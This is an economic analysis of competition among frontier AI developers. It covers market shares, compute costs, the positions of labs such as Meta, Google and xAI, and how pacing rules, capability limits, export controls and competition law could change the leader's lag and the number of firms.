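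Avner Shaked and Sutton found a related limit in *Natural Oligopolies* (1983). Suppose models A, B and C each cost $1 to run on a hard task, and a customer values A's result at $10, B's at $9.50 and C's at $6. B's developer can charge as little as $1, so A's developer can't charge more than $1.50. At that price the customer gains $8.50 from A but only $5 from C even if C is sold at cost, so C sells nothing, however many customers there are.

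The theory depends on good models costing about as much to run as poor ones. If C cost ten cents to run, it would win routine tasks that are worth $2 when A does them and $1.95 when C does. The theory also depends on customers agreeing about which model is best, and Fradkin's data suggest that they don't. It therefore fits difficult work, where a few labs compete, much better than simple work, where there is room for many cheap models.

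### The natural-monopoly argument

Some scholars expect even fewer firms. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote in a 2023 working paper that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they emphasised that a developer's costs per use fall as it serves more customers and handles more kinds of task. A 2024 RAND report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk examined whether the same market meets the conditions for a natural monopoly. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania had argued in 2022 that machine learning in general tends towards natural monopoly.

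With C for cost and Q for output, the condition for a natural monopoly is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If training a model costs $10 billion and each task costs one cent, one firm can perform a trillion tasks for $20 billion. Two firms that each perform half the tasks spend $30 billion in total, because both have to train a model.

Goldstein and Salib reply that several firms can share a market despite high fixed costs, as airlines and power plants do, if those costs are small enough compared with demand. They cite guesses that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and may have spent about $5 billion running its models.

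Goldstein and Salib also argue that the barrier shrinks quickly. By one estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, they write, railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek trained V3, a far better model, for just over $5 million. SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that the research is now done, so anyone can repeat the result for about that price.

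Their figures for the frontier are out of date. Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on research computing in the first half of 2026. 岳 reports Menlo's estimate that the industry spends $102.5 billion a year developing models, 58% of what businesses spend on using AI. Fixed costs have grown along with the market, as in Sutton's theory. But the labs spend so much because they are trying to beat each other, and a firm without rivals could spend far less, so these costs don't make AI a natural monopoly.

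Cheap training does help firms become followers, but followers earn little money. Open-weight models receive 4% of business spending on models, and Moonshot's Kimi receives 61% of that, or about 2.4% of the total. DeepSeek has 15% of open-weight spending, Z.ai's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. These shares give an HHI of at least 4,125, so business spending on followers' models is about as concentrated as spending on the leaders'. Low training costs also make it easier for new competitors to enter, and many Chinese developers entered the field after Meta, whose Llama is the most popular American family in this group.

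### The price of staying at the frontier

Anthropic's prospectus gives the clearest idea of what it now costs to compete at the frontier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. About $381 billion more is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year.

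Anthropic can't easily get out of these contracts. It owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though payments come due only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Amodei says that to limit the risk of ordering more than it can pay for, Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

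OpenAI's plans are on the same scale. It told investors in February 2026 that it would need about $600 billion of computing, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The presentation also projected that the company would burn through $278 billion in cash, an improvement on its earlier forecast.

A leader can raise such sums much more cheaply than a newcomer. In November Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The sale raised about $79 billion for roughly 5% of the company. At the $380 billion valuation of its February funding round, Anthropic would have had to sell about a fifth of the company to raise the same amount, and a startup worth $20 billion couldn't raise it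 at all.

The share offering, the largest in history, came to $107 billion, including sales by existing shareholders and a separate private placement. That would cover only about a year and a half of Anthropic's commitments at next year's rate, so the company's position at the frontier depends on revenue continuing to grow.

Chinese developers are short of chips as well as money. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If ten times the computing added 20 points, as in the earlier example, this difference would be worth 23 points, about three times the gap that Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models in the spring. The comparison exaggerates the handicap, because it covers single sites and Chinese labs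 can use several. Chinese labs have also learned a lot from the leaders, although copying doesn't put a lab in front. SpaceX isn't in front either, despite owning the largest data centre.

### How shares have moved since 2023

Menlo's yearly figures show how insecure a large share can be. Willison (2024), a programmer and widely read blogger, quotes the figures for the first two years.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
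|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | Not given |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | Not given |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

The 2024 report compared closed models' "enterprise market share", while the later figures are shares of API spending. But the changes in share are too large for this slight difference in definition to explain.

In two years, Anthropic's share rose from less than a quarter of OpenAI's to one and a half times OpenAI's. Menlo linked Anthropic's early gains to companies that moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet took the lead. Companies that changed models in 2024 cited security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%) about equally often, so a better model was probably only part of the attraction.

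OpenAI has since recovered a little. In the discussion that 许 translated, SemiAnalysis's analysts say it had stalled at the start of 2026, until GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and its programming tool Codex revived it. By July, about 60% of its revenue came from businesses. A lab can therefore lose its lead in a market and start to win it back within two years.

Losing share also does less damage in a fast-growing market. Total business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold between Menlo's last two reports. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales would have more than doubled even as its share fell from 21% to 9%. But Anthropic's sales would have grown more than sevenfold, so Google could still fall behind in funding research.

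Goldstein and Salib treat the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that newcomers can succeed. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money and computers than anyone else, yet the two startups overtook it. This is good evidence that an early advantage in technology doesn't last, but weaker evidence that newcomers can succeed today, because both startups entered when a leading model cost about $100 million or less. Every firm with a large share in 2026 was already developing models in 2023. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, similarly thinks that the extreme difficulty of building frontier models gives the leading labs a great advantage, but that no company's lead is permanent.

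### Meta's return

Llama 4 was such a failure that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rebuilt the company's whole AI organisation. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes the rebuilding. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, mainly to hire its founder Alexandr Wang and his best staff, and offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. It started building five computing sites of at least a gigawatt each. It also assigned about 3,000 engineers to create tasks for training models and began recording employees' screens so that the tasks would resemble real office work.

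Kan and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, although it scored higher than Kimi on the ECI. They judged its July update to be about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and didn't move any of their own work to it. Even on optimistic assumptions, they didn't expect Meta to match Anthropic and OpenAI before the end of the year.

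Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, both closed models, on 12 October. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the stronger model scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens, the same as Opus 5.5, so Meta no longer relies on a lower price. Meta itself says it has caught up, according to *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (Bell, 2026).

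That verdict is reasonable for October but rests on limited evidence. Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to agents, where Meta claims to lead. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra was level with Opus 5.5 that month rather than five points behind. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on kinds of task its researchers hadn't trained for than its results on familiar tasks would have predicted. However, that comparison was with Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3, so it doesn't show how the model compares with Claude or GPT. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI released better models.

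Meta has at least shown that a firm can go from failure to within a few weeks or months of the frontier in 14 months. Few others could copy its method, because advertising on Instagram and Facebook paid for it. No one knows yet whether the model will sell. In Menlo's survey, which finished on 26 September, all the firms outside the top three together had 5% of API spending. Meta was also a large customer of Anthropic, one of the leaders, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it provided 3 to 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

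Meta could also afford a failed attempt to reach the leading group, because it could use its computing to choose advertisements better or rent the chips out. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, estimate that renting out 200 megawatts of computing could bring in $10 billion a year at the prices SpaceX charges.

This weakens the barrier in Sutton's theory, which depends on costs being sunk. Suppose a firm spends $50 billion on data centres and $10 billion on research, and has a 25% chance of building a business worth $150 billion. If failure leaves it with nothing, the attempt loses money on average:

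0.25 × $150 billion − $60 billion = −$22.5 billion

If it could recover $40 billion from the data centres after failing, the attempt would be worth making:

0.25 × $150 billion + 0.75 × $40 billion − $60 billion = $7.5 billion

The calculation would change if demand for AI collapsed, because the data centres would lose value just when several labs wanted to sell them.

### Google's decline and recovery

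Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI in November 2025. By July 2026, Kan and colleagues thought Google had "faded dramatically". They found Gemini 3.5 Flash much worse in real use than on benchmarks and saw no convincing Google product for programming agents. That weakness was expensive because two companies took 70% of the year's business spending on AI programming tools, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026).

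SemiAnalysis even ranked Google fifth, and blamed its computing contracts. Google had rented out many of its AI chips for years, with no right to reclaim them early, and then had too few for training. SemiAnalysis says this also drove some of DeepMind's best researchers to leave. Meanwhile, Google was renting chips from SpaceX. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that SpaceX earns about four times as much per megawatt from that deal as other cloud companies charge. If these accounts are right, Google rented out computing cheaply on long contracts, then paid a high price for more when it ran short.

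Google recovered in the autumn, when its Gemini 4 models brought it back near the frontier, though the leaders had moved ahead again by late November. Menlo's 9% doesn't fully reflect this recovery, because companies answered its survey in September and take time to change suppliers.

Unlike a startup, Google can have a bad year without running out of money, and it even profits from a rival's success through Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment. It can therefore return to the leading group several times. But under the same commitment Google sells Anthropic some of its computing, which is its scarcest resource, so Google has to be confident that it can do without what it sells.

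### xAI as a landlord

Goldstein and Salib include xAI among the companies that have had a plausible claim to the world's best model. In 2026 its parent company, SpaceX, became a major supplier of computing to xAI's competitors. Kan and colleagues estimate SpaceX's computing sales to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had never seen a deal of this size that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice.

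SpaceX could be retreating from the race or raising money to stay in it. It receives a large income from the chips now and can take them back if it needs them for Grok. That would also deprive Anthropic and Google of capacity while SpaceX was trying to catch up with them. SpaceX is planning very large models, which suggests that it hasn't given up.

But if SpaceX used all those chips for its own models, it would lose more than $2 billion a month in rent. The leaders can therefore keep a rival small, without buying or undercutting it, by offering more for its computing capacity than it expects to earn from its own models. Merger rules based on market shares would not apply, because the companies would remain independent. Meta faces the same temptation to rent out its capacity. Kan and colleagues wrote that selling it long-term without the right to reclaim it could leave Meta's AI laboratory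 with little chance of survival.

SpaceX's position also shows that capital isn't enough. It has the largest data centre and raised about $75 billion from its share offering in June, but in PitchBook's view, xAI lacked the means to sell to large companies. xAI's recent gains among Ramp's customers may be a sign that this is changing.

### Rival lists of winners

In 2026 informed observers named several different pairs and trios.

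| Date | Source | Leading firms | Likely addition | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Executives surveyed by a16z | OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google equally | None | Expected spending |
| July | Kan and colleagues | OpenAI and Anthropic | Meta | Models, data and computing |
| October | Kharazian | Anthropic and OpenAI | SpaceXAI | Number of paying businesses |
| December | Pejic | Anthropic and Google | None | Capital and distribution |

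The executives expected OpenAI to receive 53% of their companies' 2026 spending on models, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder. Menlo's estimate for Anthropic is three times as high, though its sample is different. Buyers with large budgets apparently had little idea how fast the market would change.

Anthropic appears in every row, but the other firm listed depends on the kind of evidence used. Kan and colleagues give most weight to the quality of models and programming products, in which Google was weak in July. Pejic gives most weight to money, which Google has and OpenAI lacks. He argues that investors have no reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic unless OpenAI's shares are very cheap, and that a low share price would leave OpenAI short of money and damage its reputation.

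A low valuation wouldn't necessarily force OpenAI out of the leading group. If it raised $100 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, its existing owners would give up 7.4% of the company, or 13.8% at half that valuation. That would hurt them, but far less than letting the company fall behind for lack of computing. OpenAI also raised $110 billion privately in February, a little more than Anthropic raised in its offering and placement. It would need about two and a half rounds of that size to cover its projected $278 billion cash burn.

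The risk is that investors refuse to fund OpenAI at any reasonable price. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Another revision like that could do more harm than a disappointing share price. Pejic argues more convincingly that Google is strong than that OpenAI will exit, and together his arguments support a market with three leaders at least as well as one with two.

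### The rule of three and four

In 1976 Bruce Henderson, the founder of the Boston Consulting Group, proposed the "rule of three and four" as a rough test of whether a market had settled. Under this rule, a stable competitive market never has more than three significant competitors, and the largest has no more than four times the share of the smallest. Henderson thought a firm with less than a quarter of the leader's share couldn't compete effectively, and that two firms adjacent in rank would stop fighting over share when one was about twice as large as the other. The typical result would be shares in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

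| Market | Three named firms' shares | Largest divided by smallest | Firms with at least a quarter of the leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2025 (Menlo) | 40 / 27 / 21 | 1.9 | Three, perhaps four |
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo) | 55 / 31 / 9 | 6.1 | Two |
| Large companies' expectations for 2026 (a16z) | 53 / 18 / 18 | 2.9 | Three |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 33 / 24 / 11 | 3.0 | At least three |

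In Menlo's 2026 figures, Anthropic and OpenAI have almost exactly the shares Henderson would expect of a leader and a second firm. Google would need 55 / 4 = 13.75% to count as a significant competitor, 4.75 points more than it has. If its sales of AI inside Workspace and Google Cloud were worth another $6 for every $100 of API spending, it would pass that threshold, even after adding those sales to the total. It would need $22 to match OpenAI, so the market could count as a triopoly under the rule long before Google caught up.

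The rule did well in 2025, when the three shares were too close together to be stable by Henderson's standard and soon moved apart. But it would not have helped predict the winner. In 2024 OpenAI led by 34% to 24%, which was also too close to be stable, and the firm with the smaller share then pulled away.

Henderson offered the rule as a hypothesis about mature markets. In a market that grows fivefold in a year, a new firm can become significant without taking any customers from the leaders. If API spending doubled and Meta won a fifth of the growth, it would have 10% of the market, more than Google has now.

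## How would government rules change the lag and the number of firms?

A rule that slows only the leading lab shortens its lead, but one that slows every lab equally doesn't change it. Limits on chips and copying lengthen the lead by slowing the labs behind. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but legal limits on the speed of AI research are still proposals.

### A wait before the next model

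In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would involve. Two weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit the model to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.

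Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. A single wait can delay a lab's progress by at most 60 to 90 days, so if only the leader has to wait, its lead could shrink to one or two months. If both have to wait, each loses the same time at the same stage and the lead stays at four months.

The actual loss from one wait would be smaller, because the lab can carry on with its previous model. Suppose it gains 2 points a month with its newest model and 1.7 with the one before, and trains a new model every six months:

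Without a wait: 6 × 2 = 12 points

With a 60-day wait: 2 × 1.7 + 4 × 2 = 11.4 points

The lab loses 0.6 points, or about nine days of progress. If the newest model doubled the lab's speed from 2 points a month to 4, the lab would lose 4 points out of 24, or a month of progress, over the same wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR's comparison is with no AI help, so the speedup from one model to the next is probably smaller.

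These losses add up over several generations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 126-day delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, using a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. On their figures, a leader that observed a 60-day wait alone would lose its whole four-month lead by the time superintelligence arrived. The forecasts are very uncertain because they depend on how much AI will speed up research.

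Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which Gould and Bostock estimate would add 37 days of delay over the same period. It has also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Lifland thinks the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues. The postponement could set Anthropic back more commercially, since the leading labs have recently released models about every seven weeks.

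A legally required wait might slow followers as well as the leader, depending on how the rule is worded. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of a model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The rule would cover models above a minimum capability level that were substantially better than the last model to complete the wait. If that meant the last model from any lab, a follower could reach the leader's level without waiting. If it meant the developer's own last model, followers above the minimum would also have to wait, and the leader would keep its lead.

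An American law also wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. It could preserve the order among American labs while shortening their lead over Chinese ones. Parekh reports that, according to Amodei, this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If an American lab sold its new model during the wait, a Chinese lab could use it for research before the American lab was allowed to. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of well-resourced labs in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Lifland favours an international deal because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

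### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Amodei's essay appeared. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Such a limit could remove the capability gap without removing the lag. Suppose the leader has 174 points, a follower has 166, and both gain 2 a month. With a limit at 180, the leader reaches it after three months and the follower after seven. If each lab then needs a year to show that its safeguards are adequate, the leader can move past the limit in month 15 and the follower in month 19. The follower is still four months behind, but for eight months customers can choose between two equally capable models, and the leader can't charge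 extra for quality. If showing this took only three months, the leader would move on in month 6, before the follower reached the limit.

Strict limits would shift competition towards price and products, which would help Google and Meta more than a lab that relies on having the best model. Followers might also copy the leader's safety methods and so pass the limit faster than the leader did.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expects it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. If so, a leader could pull ahead again without exceeding the limit.

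### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The timing of the company's warnings has added to the suspicion, since it called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace.

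The charge has some economic basis because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. If testing and audits cost every covered lab $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.07% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a lab with $1 billion of annual revenue would pay 5%.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before, and replied that the company tries to put "prudence over profit". The terms of the November plan are a better defence, because they exempt companies well behind the frontier and let the government block the leaders' own models. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

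The plan would therefore do little to stop a startup from becoming a follower. It would most burden a company trying to move from follower to leader, such as Meta or SpaceX, because its new models would come under the rules just as it caught up. Elon Musk of SpaceX nevertheless welcomed the September essay, as did Altman. Their support makes it less likely that rivals saw the essay as a trick to hold them back, though they could all gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

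### More labs, faster race

Gan models how the number of competing labs might affect safety when a catastrophe at any one lab would wipe out the value of them all. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

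Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. If a lab takes T months:

chance of winning = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) for all the labs)

Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lead of a few months matters much less. A lab four months ahead of two tied rivals would have a 40% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were tied. If a wait cut its lead to two months, its chance would fall to 37%.

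A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated danger by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The term Nr rises with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The rest of the formula also rises with N because a lab that speeds up has more rivals to take the prize from. A common rule for all labs lowers the threshold to r, because some lab will win the prize however slowly they all go.

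| Labs | Threshold for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on capability. The calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

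Holding all three labs to a common rule lowers the risk far more than removing one of them does, and it leaves customers with three sellers to choose from. Even a government concerned only with safety, which might prefer two labs to three, would therefore do better to impose the rule.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of their computing used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan's formulas imply that the two rivals would finish after about 20 months and the restrained lab after 69, which would leave it with a 1% chance of winning the prize.

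The labs would also slow to the common rule's pace if they published every finding at once, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of speeding up everyone's research. In practice, labs publish results late and keep some private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published. The model also leaves customers' payments out of the labs' decisions, but a lab that could never get ahead would struggle to charge enough to pay for its research.

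The actual agreement among American companies is much weaker. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, raising safety research to 25% of computing still leaves a 54% risk, because the labs respond by racing harder.

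### Restricting chips and copying

Export controls slow the follower rather than the leader. In the earlier copying example, the leader gained 2 points a month, the follower gained 1.2 from its own research, and copying closed 10% of the gap each month. The table shows where the lag settles if chip controls reduce the follower's own progress to 1 point a month and limits on distillation halve the rate of copying.

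| Restriction | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| Chips | 10 | 5 |
| Copying | 16 | 8 |
| Both | 20 | 10 |

Imposed separately, one restriction adds one month to the lag and the other adds four. Together they add six months, because a follower with fewer chips relies more on copying.

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, tightening the limits at some times and loosening them at others. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei wants tighter controls and supports three bills, which Mowshowitz lists. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American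 limits on chipmaking equipment.

Tighter controls would help offset the lead American labs lose in a slowdown. If controls added a month to their lead over Chinese followers, the labs could lose a month to waiting periods and keep the same lead. Controls would also benefit the leaders commercially more clearly than the waiting period would, because Chinese developers make most of the cheap models that limit the leaders' prices.

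Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has taken the other side of this argument all year, according to Parekh. He has long maintained that export bans encourage China to build its own chip industry. There are signs of this. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But serving a small model takes far less computing than training a frontier one, and China's largest data centres are still much smaller than America's.

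The legal limits on distillation are weaker. Leading labs' terms of service forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models, but these terms are hard to enforce against a foreign company that uses false names. Copyright offers little help, since the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that purely AI-generated material doesn't qualify for protection. None of Amodei's five principles for legislation deals with distillation. For now, labs depend mostly on blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning.

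A legal ban would also be incomplete, because once a foreign developer had distilled a closed model and published the weights of its own, American companies could build on those weights without dealing with the original lab. Both kinds of restriction could protect the leading labs from followers, but neither would protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from one another, since all three can buy the same chips.

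### Competition law

Competition authorities have looked mostly at the labs' ties to cloud companies. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the labs to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds, which could make it harder to switch providers. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company.

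In July 2025 the British competition authority's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules in cloud computing. In November the European Commission opened investigations into whether the same two companies' cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest technology platforms. Rules that made it easier to switch cloud providers would help labs bargain for computing, but they wouldn't make it cheap enough for many new firms to reach the frontier.

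In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, an American court barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, so phone makers can offer ChatGPT or Claude as well. The Justice Department had earlier dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. A sale could have made Anthropic more independent of a rival, but it could also have discouraged the investments that allowed young labs to keep up with Google.

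Competition law might also prevent labs from slowing down together. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge many others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines joint safety testing, sharing incident reports and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The agreement to pause most obviously conflicts with competition law because it restricts output.

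It would be reasonable to suspect the motives of labs that agreed to slow down. Suppose two labs each spend $6 billion on a new model every six months. If they agreed to train one every nine months instead, each would save $4 billion a year, and customers would wait longer for improvements. The same agreement could both protect the public and raise profits, and a court would struggle to tell which purpose came first.

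Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter labs from cooperating. The authorities' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, lapsed in 2024. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety work that same year. Felstead proposes new guidance and legal protection modelled on existing laws for joint research. Gan notes that one of those laws already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Sharing safety tests is therefore unlikely to be illegal, but the accord's regular meetings on standards could cause legal trouble if the companies also discussed release dates or prices. A waiting period required by law would avoid most of this risk, because the labs wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

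### The government as a customer

A government can also change market shares by refusing to buy from a lab. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence contracts and from contractors' work on them. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the government.

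The direct loss was small. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, or 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The effect on other customers could be larger if contractors stopped using Claude altogether to avoid having to separate their military work from the rest. Suppose a tenth of Anthropic's API sales moved to OpenAI. With Menlo's shares, Anthropic would fall from 55% to 49.5% and OpenAI would rise from 31% to 36.5%:

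49.5² + 36.5² + 9² ≈ 3,864

The HHI would fall by about 200 points, which would normally suggest a more competitive market, even though the affected customers would have one fewer supplier. Anthropic's share of API spending actually rose by 15 percentage points in the year of the dispute, so any loss of this kind was much smaller than its gains elsewhere.

In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

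The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer of a closed model has some of this ability, so the government could use the same argument against OpenAI or Google. The argument is harder to use against an open-weight model that the military runs on its own computers. American developers of such models could therefore win government work even if their models were months behind.
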